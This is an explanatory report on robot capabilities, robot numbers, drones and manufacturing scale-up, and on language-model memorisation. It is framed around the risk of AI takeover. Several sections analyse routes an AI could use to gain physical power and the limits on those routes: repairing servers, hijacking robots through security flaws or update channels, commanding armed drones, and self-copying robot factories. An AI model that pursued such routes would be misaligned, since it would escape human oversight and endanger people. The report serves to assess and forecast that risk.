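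But the Olympic results were weaker than the videos suggested. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded about 52% of the time on average, and that the robot using a key was about five times slower than a person. It oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had trained on that particular lock. Brooks still seems wrong about what developers can teach a robot to do by sight alone, but he may be right that teaching one task after another will not produce general dexterity. That depends on transfer, which is a robot's ability to perform a learned skill with new objects or in new places without retraining.

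Brooks's ten-year estimate covers only humanoids that earn money. A wheeled machine with a simple gripper could be dangerous or useful to an AI without resembling a person. Brooks openly acknowledges that the wheeled robots he sells compete with humanoids for investment.

### Fourteen tasks in February 2026

Rivière and Denain graded robots on fourteen tasks for Epoch AI, judging the best robot at each task. The lowest grade, "early research stage", means robots have shown only fragments of the task. "Significant limits in lab" means they have the separate skills, but with severe constraints. "Validated in lab" means most of the task works reasonably reliably in a controlled setting. "Pilot deployment" means limited use in the real world, and "production deployment" means robots do the job commercially with proven value.

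| Task | Grade | Reliability and speed | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick warehouse items of varied weight and fragility | Production | Over 99%; close to human speed | Thousands of object types, in a space designed for the robot |
| Inspect pipes and seabeds underwater | Production | Probably well above 99% | Works in open water; needs no handling |
| Deliver food | Pilot | High, according to practitioners; about 7 km/h on wheels | Small zones only |
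| Take a person through a large building | Pilot | No direct figures; about walking pace or slower | Largely untested in new buildings |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | About 95%; a quarter of human speed | None shown |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% on T-shirts, 75% on harder items such as jeans; often five to ten times slower | 50 new items in a new home |
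| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Often fails at the first try; slow | New homes and new items |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Nobody has tried the full task | None shown |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits | Often low or unclear; three to five times slower | None shown |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | No robot does all of it | Some, for wiping and putting away |
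| Water plants | Significant limits | Spills water; up to twice as slow | None shown |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Parts of the task only; about ten times slower | None shown |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Early research | A person does all the screwing | None shown |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single skills only; a sandwich takes 2.5 times as long | None shown |

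Robots can fold towels well, but they still struggle with a mixed basket of clothes. DYNA's robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. In an earlier test, a DYNA robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without help. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60% of a human's, but that may be generous, since one napkin about every 100 seconds would be slow for a person. Physical Intelligence's robots can fold jeans, but at least ten times more slowly than a person, and they can fold shirts only if somebody has buttoned them first.

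Warehouse picking shows what makes a task easy for robots. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items ranging from books to bags of sweets out of storage and stows them in compartments. It works in an area without people, barely moves from its spot and calls for help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists put its reliability at 99% in interviews and thought it might even be 99.9%, which would mean one failure in a thousand picks instead of ten.

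Connecting cables inside a PC case may be the most informative task for judging the risk of takeover. It is the closest task on the list to replacing a failed part in a server, which an AI would have to do repeatedly to manage without people. Robots can plug in rigid connectors that are easy to reach, and in one experiment they succeeded every time, taking 27 seconds per connector. Connectors on flexible cables are much harder to plug in, but the Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability with them at human speed. As of February 2026, however, no robot had attempted the whole job in a cramped case where it could hardly see.

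Moving around is much further along, and it matters more for machines that use force than for machines that do repairs. Thousands of autonomous trucks haul ore in remote mines, and drones inspect caves and boilers without satellite navigation. The main limit on mobile robots is energy. The best four-legged robots and most long-endurance drones run for about two hours.

Rivière and Denain say speed is a smaller obstacle than reliability because a slow robot can work 20 hours a day. But a robot that takes four times as long as a person does only five hours' worth of human work in that time. To match a person's eight-hour shift, it could take at most 2.5 times as long. Speed hardly matters in a home, since the owner can go out while the robot folds laundry.

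They consider transfer the main bottleneck, and note that most demonstrations show a robot that developers trained for one task in one setting. The grades make robots look more versatile than they are, because the best robot for each task is usually a different machine, and no robot in the table could do even half the tasks. Many of the figures come from the companies that built the robots.

### Small errors over many steps

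A robot can do each part of a job well and still usually fail at the whole. If every step succeeds with probability $p$, and the failures are independent, a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. At 95% per step, a job of 20 steps comes out at

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36,$$

or 36%. To finish nine jobs out of ten, the robot would need to get about 99.5% of the steps right.

Retrying changes this a great deal. Let $r$ be the share of failures that the robot notices and can still undo, and allow it one more attempt at each of those. The chance of finishing becomes

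$$\bigl[\,p+(1-p)\,r\,p\,\bigr]^{n}.$$

If the robot can recover from half its failures, its chance of finishing the job rises from 36% to 59%. If it can recover from all of them, the chance reaches 95%, and the retries add only about one attempt to the whole job. This makes laundry, where a bad fold does no harm, better suited to robots than cooking, where a burnt onion can't be restored.

The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is often false. A robot that misjudged the position of a handle may misjudge it again. In RoboColiseum, a simulated test described in 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, researchers took away a language model's record of its earlier actions. With the record, the robot put blocks into a box in all four layouts. Without it, the robot succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block and then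 kept repeating the same failed movement. The researchers also removed the feedback that told the model how far each movement had missed its target. The robot still recovered from many of its errors, but more slowly. Its success at following instructions fell only from 90% to 80%, but its average time rose from about 33 minutes to 58.

### Households and a car factory

Robots fail about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of data about AI (Ticong, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*). The figure comes from BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of everyday chores that Stanford researchers built in simulation. Each chore takes many steps, so errors compound. A robot that got 90% of its steps right would complete about 12% of 20-step chores, and at 97% per step it would complete 54%. The chores vary in length, so this is only an illustration,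 but it shows that a robot can get most steps right and still fail most chores, and that its score could rise quickly with small improvements per step.

BEHAVIOR is simulated, so its results are weak evidence about how robots cope with dirty sensors or worn-out motors. They don't conflict with DYNA's towel results, because DYNA repeats one short task with uniform items, while BEHAVIOR's tasks are long and varied. The index also came out in April, before the autumn's models.

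On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for robots. Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable vision-language-action model. The most striking result came from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik, took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

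This was a proof of concept. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose how long the trial lasted, how many attempts it included or how quickly the robot had to work. It is also unclear whether one success meant a single bracket or a whole set of ten. If it meant a single bracket, the robot would get a whole set right only about 66% of the time, far less often than if it meant a whole set.

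Apptronik's chief executive said that a few weeks of additional training improved the model markedly and that its performance dropped only slightly on the real production line. That is mildly encouraging about how well training carries over to real work, although a production line is one of the most predictable workplaces.

Google DeepMind's other test results were more uneven. It tried the model on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists several where the model greatly outperformed an earlier one. The success rate rose from 0 to 93% for closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% for taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains for one generation, but a robot that fails at sweeping about half the time would still need a person nearby.

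### Language models at the controls

Until recently, general language models were poor at moving robots. In July 2026 tests, Anthropic found that they handled objects far better when they supervised a smaller vision-language-action model than when they controlled the arm directly. But the two models together usually did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the language model sometimes interfered when it shouldn't have. The strongest language models helped on tasks that the vision-language-action model could not do by itself.

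On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general model that people use mostly for office work and programming. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee gave the model a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. By the fifth attempt, it had painted a good likeness.

A language model controls a robot much the way it controls a computer. It looks at the camera images, writes code to move the robot, and looks again. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The company gave several models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, and set them ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written.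 It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Forty of Astra's successes came from four tasks that it never failed: walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other six tasks, it succeeded 21 times out of 60. The piano task was fairly lenient, because an episode counted as a success if the last keys the robot pressed matched the melody, whatever it had played before.

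The models did worst at household chores. Together they put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine. This is the best evidence for the laundry remark, and it comes from November 2026. It applies to language models that write code for a robot they have barely practised with, while systems that developers trained on thousands of demonstrations can fold clothes. In the RoboColiseum test, all four language models also did worse than a specialised policy at tasks such as pouring and opening doors, though they were better at following instructions and judging space. One recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the researchers told it to use the handles.

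Artificial Analysis tested the humanoid only in simulation. Simulated results carry over to the real world less well for handling objects than for walking, so the perfect walking score is probably more trustworthy than the score for fitting parts. Every model had also practised the task, so the test does not show how well a model would perform an unfamiliar one.

Tests on physical robots are rarer because they are expensive, and people can game them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished on RoboArena, a public ranking that relies on volunteers to compare pairs of policies. Playground, a company that evaluates robot models, reports in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) that the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark.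 Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing charges, while an American household pays an average of $175 for a whole visit from a professional cleaner.

Playground also finds that progress has sped up. In August 2025, the best policy could do 17% of the tasks on its five benchmarks reliably, meaning in at least four attempts out of five. That figure reached 25% a year later and 43% three months after that. Language models now hold the first two places in its ranking, above every model built specifically for robots. Most of the recent jump in the ranking came from two models released within eight days of each other, so it is too early to call it a trend. Playground suggests that the AI companies have begun to train their general models specifically for robot control, since the newest ones are much better at it than their programming skill would predict.

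## How many robots there are and who could direct them

Existing robots can receive better software overnight, but new robots have to be built. The physical force an AI could use in the next few years therefore depends largely on which machines already exist and who gives them orders.

### The count

Most robots used commercially are in factories. According to the International Federation of Robotics release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China.

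Counts of warehouse robots are less complete. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, based on a sample of 238 service robot suppliers. The real total is probably higher, since Amazon alone announced its millionth warehouse robot in July 2025. Households bought about 34 million robots in 2025, mostly vacuum cleaners and other domestic machines.

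Humanoids are a tiny part of the total, though they get most of the attention. IFR puts 2025 sales at about 7,000, counting only full-size models for commercial and professional use. Denain and Rivière, who also graded the fourteen tasks, estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Epoch AI, 2026) that makers produced about 16,000 humanoids of all sizes that year.

The number of humanoid robots has risen steeply since then, though nobody knows exactly by how much. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000 for the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 worldwide to over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) reports the highest figure, which comes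 from a Chinese industry committee. The two highest counts both come from Chinese industry groups, which have a reason to prefer large numbers. Even 40,000 humanoids would be less than 1% of the number of industrial robots in use.

Few humanoids do useful work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, says in Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) that research institutions and companies seeking to generate training data bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Carmakers run pilots with fewer than 100 humanoids per plant. AgiBot, the largest maker, has more than 300 robots performing and guiding visitors at a theme park in Hengqin and 100 working as shopping guides in ASDA stores. Another of its models does factory work, testing tablet computers on a production line in Nanchang.

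Robot taxis are fewer still but do far more on their own. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). Its Chinese competitor Pony.ai had 2,768 at the end of September, according to DoNews' *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%，加速扩大海内外城市覆盖与车队规模*. WeRide had more than 1,800 in July, as Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) reports. The three companies' fleets total about 8,500, not counting Baidu's service in 30 cities. By comparison, New York alone licenses more than 13,000 yellow taxis. But Waymo's cars completed over 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

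### Who or what controls them

Nobody publishes the share of robots that act on their own judgement, but rough estimates are possible because the kinds of robot differ so much.

| Machine | What decides its movements | What an AI would gain by controlling it |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Nearly always a script, sometimes with a camera to correct the aim | Power to stop or spoil production, and to injure people within reach |
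| Warehouse robot | Usually central software that assigns jobs; some robots find their own way across a mapped floor | Goods moved around one building |
| Humanoid | A mixture of scripts, trained models and remote operators | A few hours of clumsy work per battery charge |
| Robot taxi | The car itself nearly all the time, with remote staff to help when it gets stuck | Heavy vehicles that can block roads or hit people, until they need charging |
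| Robot vacuum cleaner | The robot itself, within one home | Cameras and microphones in some homes, but no useful force |

The 5 million industrial robots would be of limited use to an AI because most are bolted to the floor and have a tool that fits one task. An AI could perhaps write a new program for a welding arm within minutes, but someone would still have to change the tool and bring different parts. The arms would be much more useful to an AI that controlled whole factories and their suppliers, because robotic arms already help make other robots.

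Probably only a small share of humanoids act independently. IFR defines a humanoid as a robot that must operate autonomously, yet it reports that most current applications are specialised and "often require human teleoperation", in which a person steers the robot from a distance. Robot taxis are much more independent but still rely on people. Stumpf (2026) points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that Waymo will need more teleoperators as well as more cars. People also clean, charge and repair the cars.

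### Hijacked robots

Outsiders can take over some commercial robots. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take complete control of several models made by Unitree, including humanoids. The attack could also spread from one robot to others nearby. In 2024, intruders took over Ecovacs vacuum cleaners in several American cities and shouted abuse at the owners through the loudspeakers.

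An AI that was good at finding security holes could presumably find more of them in robots. AgiBot and Unitree together ship about three-quarters of the world's humanoids, according to ChinaTechNews, so a single flaw could expose a large share of them. An AI might not need a flaw if a manufacturer had put it in charge of sending out software updates.

Hijacking a robot does not necessarily give the hijacker the skill to operate it. If a human operator normally steers the robot, the hijacker has to steer it instead, and even the best language model in the humanoid test put no laundry in the washing machine. The owner can also switch the robot off or wait for its battery to run down. Hijacked humanoids could hurt people and cause panic, but at present numbers they could hardly hold a building for a day.

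### Armed drones

Armed drones are the strongest evidence that machines can use force before humanoids work well. A drone needs no hands, and armies already use drones in enormous numbers. Because of the war in Ukraine, makers now produce over 2 million first-person-view drones a year, Denain and Rivière report. These are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, often straight into the target. Production began in workshops rather than conventional factories. Manufacturers worldwide made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, most for civilian use.

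No reliable public figure exists for how many armed drones choose their own targets. Most first-person-view drones still have a human pilot, although some can steer themselves over the last stretch once the pilot has picked a target. Long-range attack drones mostly fly to coordinates that people entered before launch, so they are more like factory robots following a script than machines that choose their own targets. Armies want more autonomy because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but nobody can call back a drone that is operating without a link.

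An AI that wanted to use these drones by itself would run into several limits:

- Soldiers carry most small drones to within range of the target, fit the battery and the explosive, and launch them.
- Most attack drones fly only once. Two million a year comes to about 5,500 a day, so an army that used them as fast as makers built them would run short soon after deliveries stopped.
- Reusable drones need people to charge, repair and rearm them.
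- The orders travel through military networks and chains of command. An AI would have to break into these, or persuade people to let it in.

These limits protect people well against an AI that steals drones from outside. They protect people much less if an army puts an AI in command, because soldiers would keep launching and supplying the drones on its orders. Karnofsky mentions both possibilities, and the second seems more worrying because it requires no hacking and armies have a military reason to give an AI command.

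Drones are also better at destroying things than at running them. In Ukraine they have made movement near the front extremely dangerous, but occupying a town still takes soldiers. An AI that guarded a data centre with drones would still need people for repairs.

### How fast the numbers could grow

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027. Demand for robots would then be almost unlimited, and money would hardly limit production. The last column of the table gives their estimates of yearly production by the end of 2030.

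| Machine | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production | Yearly rate at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million likely |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Factories are the first obstacle. A new one takes six to nine months to build in China when everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. An American car plant can switch to another product faster, in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

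The scarcest parts are reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six of the planetary type, and the world makes about 3 million of those a year. That would be enough for

$$\frac{3\ \text{million reducers a year}}{6\ \text{reducers per humanoid}} = 500{,}000\ \text{humanoids a year},$$

and only if nobody else bought any. Cameras and batteries, by contrast, are plentiful. The calculation assumes simple hands. Tesla's current humanoid has about 50 motor units in each hand, and if most makers built hands like that, each robot might need three times as many reducers or more. The hands that an AI would want for repair work may therefore be among the hardest parts to make in large numbers. Simple grippers may be enough for many jobs, however, and reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do. Denain and Rivière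 expect output to quadruple at least by 2030.

Robots are also getting cheaper. Chinese makers sell four-legged robots for over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics does, and the cheapest costs about $1,600.

Forecasters have also become more optimistic. In 2024, Goldman Sachs expected makers to ship 1.4 million humanoids in 2035. Bank of America now expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, as Reuters reports, while IDC forecasts more than 750,000 by 2030. Denain and Rivière project that makers would be producing about 75 million a year by 2031 if the recent doubling time continued, but they don't trust this projection because the trend starts from almost nothing and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or publicity. Growth in the industrial robot market is more typical of a mature technology. IFR expects installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000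 in 2029, or about 7% a year.

### The industrial explosion argument

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people manage the factories and do the work. *The industrial explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, drops that assumption. The argument begins with AI that can do all the thinking involved in running an economy, and then goes through three stages:

1. AI directs human workers. Forethought estimates that better instructions could double what each worker produces, better management could triple what firms produce, and twice as many people might do manual work. Multiplied together, these come to about ten times today's physical output within a few years.
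2. Robots replace the human workers. Forethought thinks that factories run entirely by AI and robots could then copy themselves about once a year, even with current physical technology.
3. Extremely small machines build things almost atom by atom. This stage is much more speculative.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the world has 100,000 humanoids at the end of 2026. This is roughly the number made in 2025 plus Bank of America's estimate for 2026. If the number doubles every $T$ years and no robots wear out, reaching a billion takes

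$$t = T\,\log_2\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} \approx 13.3\,T .$$

If the number of humanoids doubled every year, there would be a billion in early 2040. Doubling every six months would move that date to 2033, and doubling every two years would move it to 2053. The starting number matters far less, because starting with only 50,000 humanoids would add just one doubling.

With one doubling a year, as in this illustration, makers would add 100,000 humanoids in 2027 and 800,000 in 2030, which is between the IDC and Bank of America forecasts. Under the industrial explosion argument, unlike a normal market forecast, the doubling would continue long after that. In the year the total reached one billion, factories would have to build 500 million humanoids, a thousand times as many as today's supply of reducers allows.

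History gives the argument some support. During the Second World War, American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and tank production about 4.5-fold, according to figures that Denain and Rivière collected. But the United States achieved this partly by converting existing car factories. The synthetic rubber industry had to start from almost nothing and took four years to build, despite plenty of government money.

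Robot factories that copied themselves would need chips, electricity and metals as well as reducers, and the slowest of these to supply would limit how fast they could multiply. A new copper mine often takes more than ten years to open. AI might shorten that, but some of the delay comes from permits and local opposition, which better engineering won't remove. Forethought's tenfold estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. If the three factors were 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would grow only 4.5-fold.

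AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. That is close to true by definition, because steering a robot from a distance is a remote job. Human operators regularly get robots to do things that the robots' own software can't, so existing robots could probably do much more with better software. However, the article adds that current AI systems are not close to doing every remote job.

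The second stage is out of reach for the robots of 2026, which can't yet cable a PC, let alone build a factory. Denain and Rivière expect robots that build robots to become important eventually, but only after many capable robots are already at work. The first stage could come sooner because it requires AI that can manage people and factories, and workers willing to follow its instructions, rather than better robots.

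## How much language models memorise and what else they learn

Sceptics deny language models originality more often than any other ability. They say a model can only repeat what it has read. An AI limited in this way could still do damage, since a lot of hacking uses known techniques on computers that nobody has updated. But it would struggle to carry out a takeover, which would put it in situations nobody has written about. Researchers can test much of the sceptics' claim by measuring how much text a model stores and examining what else it has learned.

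### The stochastic parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called a language model a stochastic parrot, a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data "without any reference to meaning". The phrase spread far beyond computer science, and its popular meaning is simpler. In *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, Skuse describes the sceptics as believing that models are "simply memorising and regurgitating" their training data.

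The linguist Emily Bender helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot". In an October 2024 interview, published as *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she explained that "stochastic" means random but following a probability distribution, "so it's parroting things back, but not verbatim". She said that language pairs form with meaning, that a model trained on sequences of letters has only the form, and that its output is true or useful only by chance.

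Margaret Mitchell, another of the 2021 authors, wrote in a 2026 post that language models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text". A commenter quotes the post under *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. According to the essay's author, Mitchell also says that whole AI systems, as opposed to the language models inside them, are not stochastic parrots.

Bender's remark about chance seems the weakest part of her account. A model that answers 95% of unfamiliar questions correctly is not doing so by chance in any ordinary sense. She may mean that the training isn't designed to produce true answers, which is a fair description of text prediction but not of reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks.

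### Four claims under one name

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* identifies seven claims that people make with the phrase "stochastic parrot", and argues that critics who lose the argument over one can switch to another without saying so. Four claims are enough for the question of capability.

| Claim about language models | What would count against it | Can people test it? |
|---|---|---|
| They copy text | Useful output that appears nowhere in the training data | Yes |
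| They recombine text statistically | Correct answers where word patterns in the data give no help | Only if the critic says which statistics |
| They have no inner model of what text is about | Internal states that track the subject and steer the output | Yes |
| They do not understand | Depends on what understanding means | Only under some definitions |

The strict version of the claim about recombination, that a language model is a Markov chain, is wrong, because a language model can continue a ten-token sequence that no one has ever written. A Markov chain program takes the last few words, counts what followed them in its data, and picks the next word in proportion to the counts. This fails when the program needs much context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, and even a training set of 15 trillion tokens contains almost none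 of them, so there would usually be nothing to count.

Another commenter under the essay replies that the 2021 paper never equated the two. It made the weaker claim that models predict a token from its context. That rules out hardly anything, since a proof of a new theorem also recombines familiar symbols.

The 2021 paper also says that a model's text is not grounded in "any model of the world". In a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the passage, the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) takes this to mean that a language model reflects how people talk and not how things are. Salvaggio thinks access to a live railway timetable changes little, because the model receives the train's position as more text. That may be right about meaning, but it matters little for capability, since a signaller in a windowless room also knows the trains only through symbols on a screen and can still cause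 a crash.

No experiment on a model could show whether understanding requires being accountable to others for what one says, as some people claim. Lacking that accountability would not make an AI worse at breaking into computers.

### What counts as memorised

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave a precise definition of copying. A passage $s$ is extractable with $k$ tokens of context if two things hold:

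1. The training data contain some string $p$ of $k$ tokens followed directly by $s$.
2. Given $p$, the model produces exactly $s$ when it always picks the most probable next token.

If the training data include the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes the first four words with the right digits, the number is extractable. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) confirms that researchers still commonly measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage and checking whether it produces the rest.

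Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of freely available models, on its 825 gigabytes of training text. Given part of a passage, a model had to reproduce the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words, without an error. Models reproduced more when they were larger or were given more of the preceding text. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated passages, the largest model, with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), completed 33% of the sampled passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The models could rarely reproduce passages that appeared only a few times in the training data.

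A model can continue "2, 4, 6, 8" without having seen that sequence, so a correct completion does not always show memorisation. To allow for this, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on different data. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. After a similar comparison on randomly chosen passages, the researchers estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

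Developers can reduce memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data. In another set of models, doing so cut the share of extractable passages from 3.6% to 1.2% among passages that had originally appeared fewer than 35 times.

### Whole books

An average can hide a lot of copying in a few places. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 200 individual books on 14 models whose parameters anyone can download. They calculated the probability that a model would continue a 50-token extract with exactly the next 50 tokens of the book. This is the product of the probabilities of the separate tokens:

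$$p_z=\prod_{t=51}^{100} p(z_t\mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce a whole 50-token extract only about once in 200 attempts, since $0.9^{50}\approx 0.5\%$. The researchers counted an extract as memorised if the model's probability of reproducing it was at least 0.1%, and they repeated the test every ten characters through each book.

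Most models had memorised almost nothing of most books. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. It had memorised only about 0.6% of extracts from Books3, the collection of pirated books in its training data, but these included nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* novel. For 43% of *Harry Potter*, it would produce the next 50 tokens correctly at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by one of the authors who sued Meta, each model had a 1% or greater chance of doing so for less than 0.4% of the book.

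The researchers then gave Llama the first few words of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output. With a little help at the ends of chapters, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is an exact match.

To check whether Llama could pass the test by guessing well rather than remembering, the researchers tried the test on books published in 2025, after Llama's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no extract came close to the threshold.

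Tech companies that deny their models contain copies are wrong about some models and some books. The figures are more likely to be too low than too high. Llama's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from 12.5% to nearly 80% when the model was given a longer extract to start from. A test for exact copies also misses close paraphrase, such as a passage with one word changed in every sentence.

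### How much text fits in a model

Extraction tests can only find copies that somebody looks for. Another approach is to ask how much a model could possibly store. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, treat memory as compression. The more probable a model finds a passage, the fewer bits a computer needs to write the passage down with the model's help. But some of that saving comes from general knowledge, such as grammar or arithmetic, so they compare the model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge. The number of bits that the model has memorised about a passage $x$ is

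$$m(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{model}}(x),\,p_{\text{ref}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}.$$

If the passage takes 100 bits to encode with the reference model and 20 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 80 bits of it.

To find how much a model can memorise, Morris and colleagues trained small networks on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. As they added more data, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised the limit only slightly, from 3.51 bits to 3.83.

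At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}\ \text{parameters}\times3.6\ \text{bits}}{8\ \text{bits per byte}}=3.6\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token, which is typical of English, that is 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times what such a model can hold. The estimate falls to 38 terabytes using the average token length in the GPT-Neo data, and Morris and colleagues put it at around 7 terabytes. Text also compresses well, so counting characters exaggerates the mismatch. But even at only 3 bits of information per token, the data would come to 5.6 terabytes, about 1,600 times the model's capacity.

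The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain. The paper lists capacities for networks with at most 7 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the model in this calculation. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) finds only about 0.8 bits for networks memorising random labels. The argument would still hold if the capacity were ten times higher, and would be stronger if it were lower.

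By this calculation, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold less than a thousandth of its training data, so it cannot work by storing all the data and looking up answers. It could still copy a great deal, since 3.6 gigabytes is enough for about 7,000 novels of half a megabyte each, even without compression. A trillion-parameter model could hold 450 gigabytes by the same calculation, or about 8% of the compressed data. Any space a model uses to store text is unavailable for anything else.

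A model's lack of space does not prove that it contains anything better than statistics. It means that training has to discard nearly all the detail, but what remains could be a set of crude rules of thumb. Morris and colleagues found more encouraging evidence with real text. Their models memorised individual passages until the models reached capacity. With still more data, they memorised less about each passage and began to learn patterns that also helped with text they had not seen.

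### What researchers find inside models

Interpretability research tries to work out how the numbers inside a network produce its output. One of its clearest results comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), for which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 50 makes 37. They gave it the answers to about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got those right and nearly all the others wrong, as one would expect from memorisation. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too.

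The researchers worked out how it did this. The network turns each number into an angle, as if it were the position of a hand on the clock, and stores the sine and cosine. It then combines the two numbers using an identity from school trigonometry,

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

where $w$ sets how fast the hand turns. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct. It does this for several values of $w$ and adds up the results, so that the right answer stands out from its neighbours. When the researchers removed the parts of the calculation that used these values, the network failed. When they removed the rest, it worked as well as before.

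Nobody had taught the network trigonometry. It found a general method that used trigonometry because that method gave the right answers. This is strong evidence that training on examples can produce more than a table of those examples. But the network was tiny and did only addition, which people already knew how to do.

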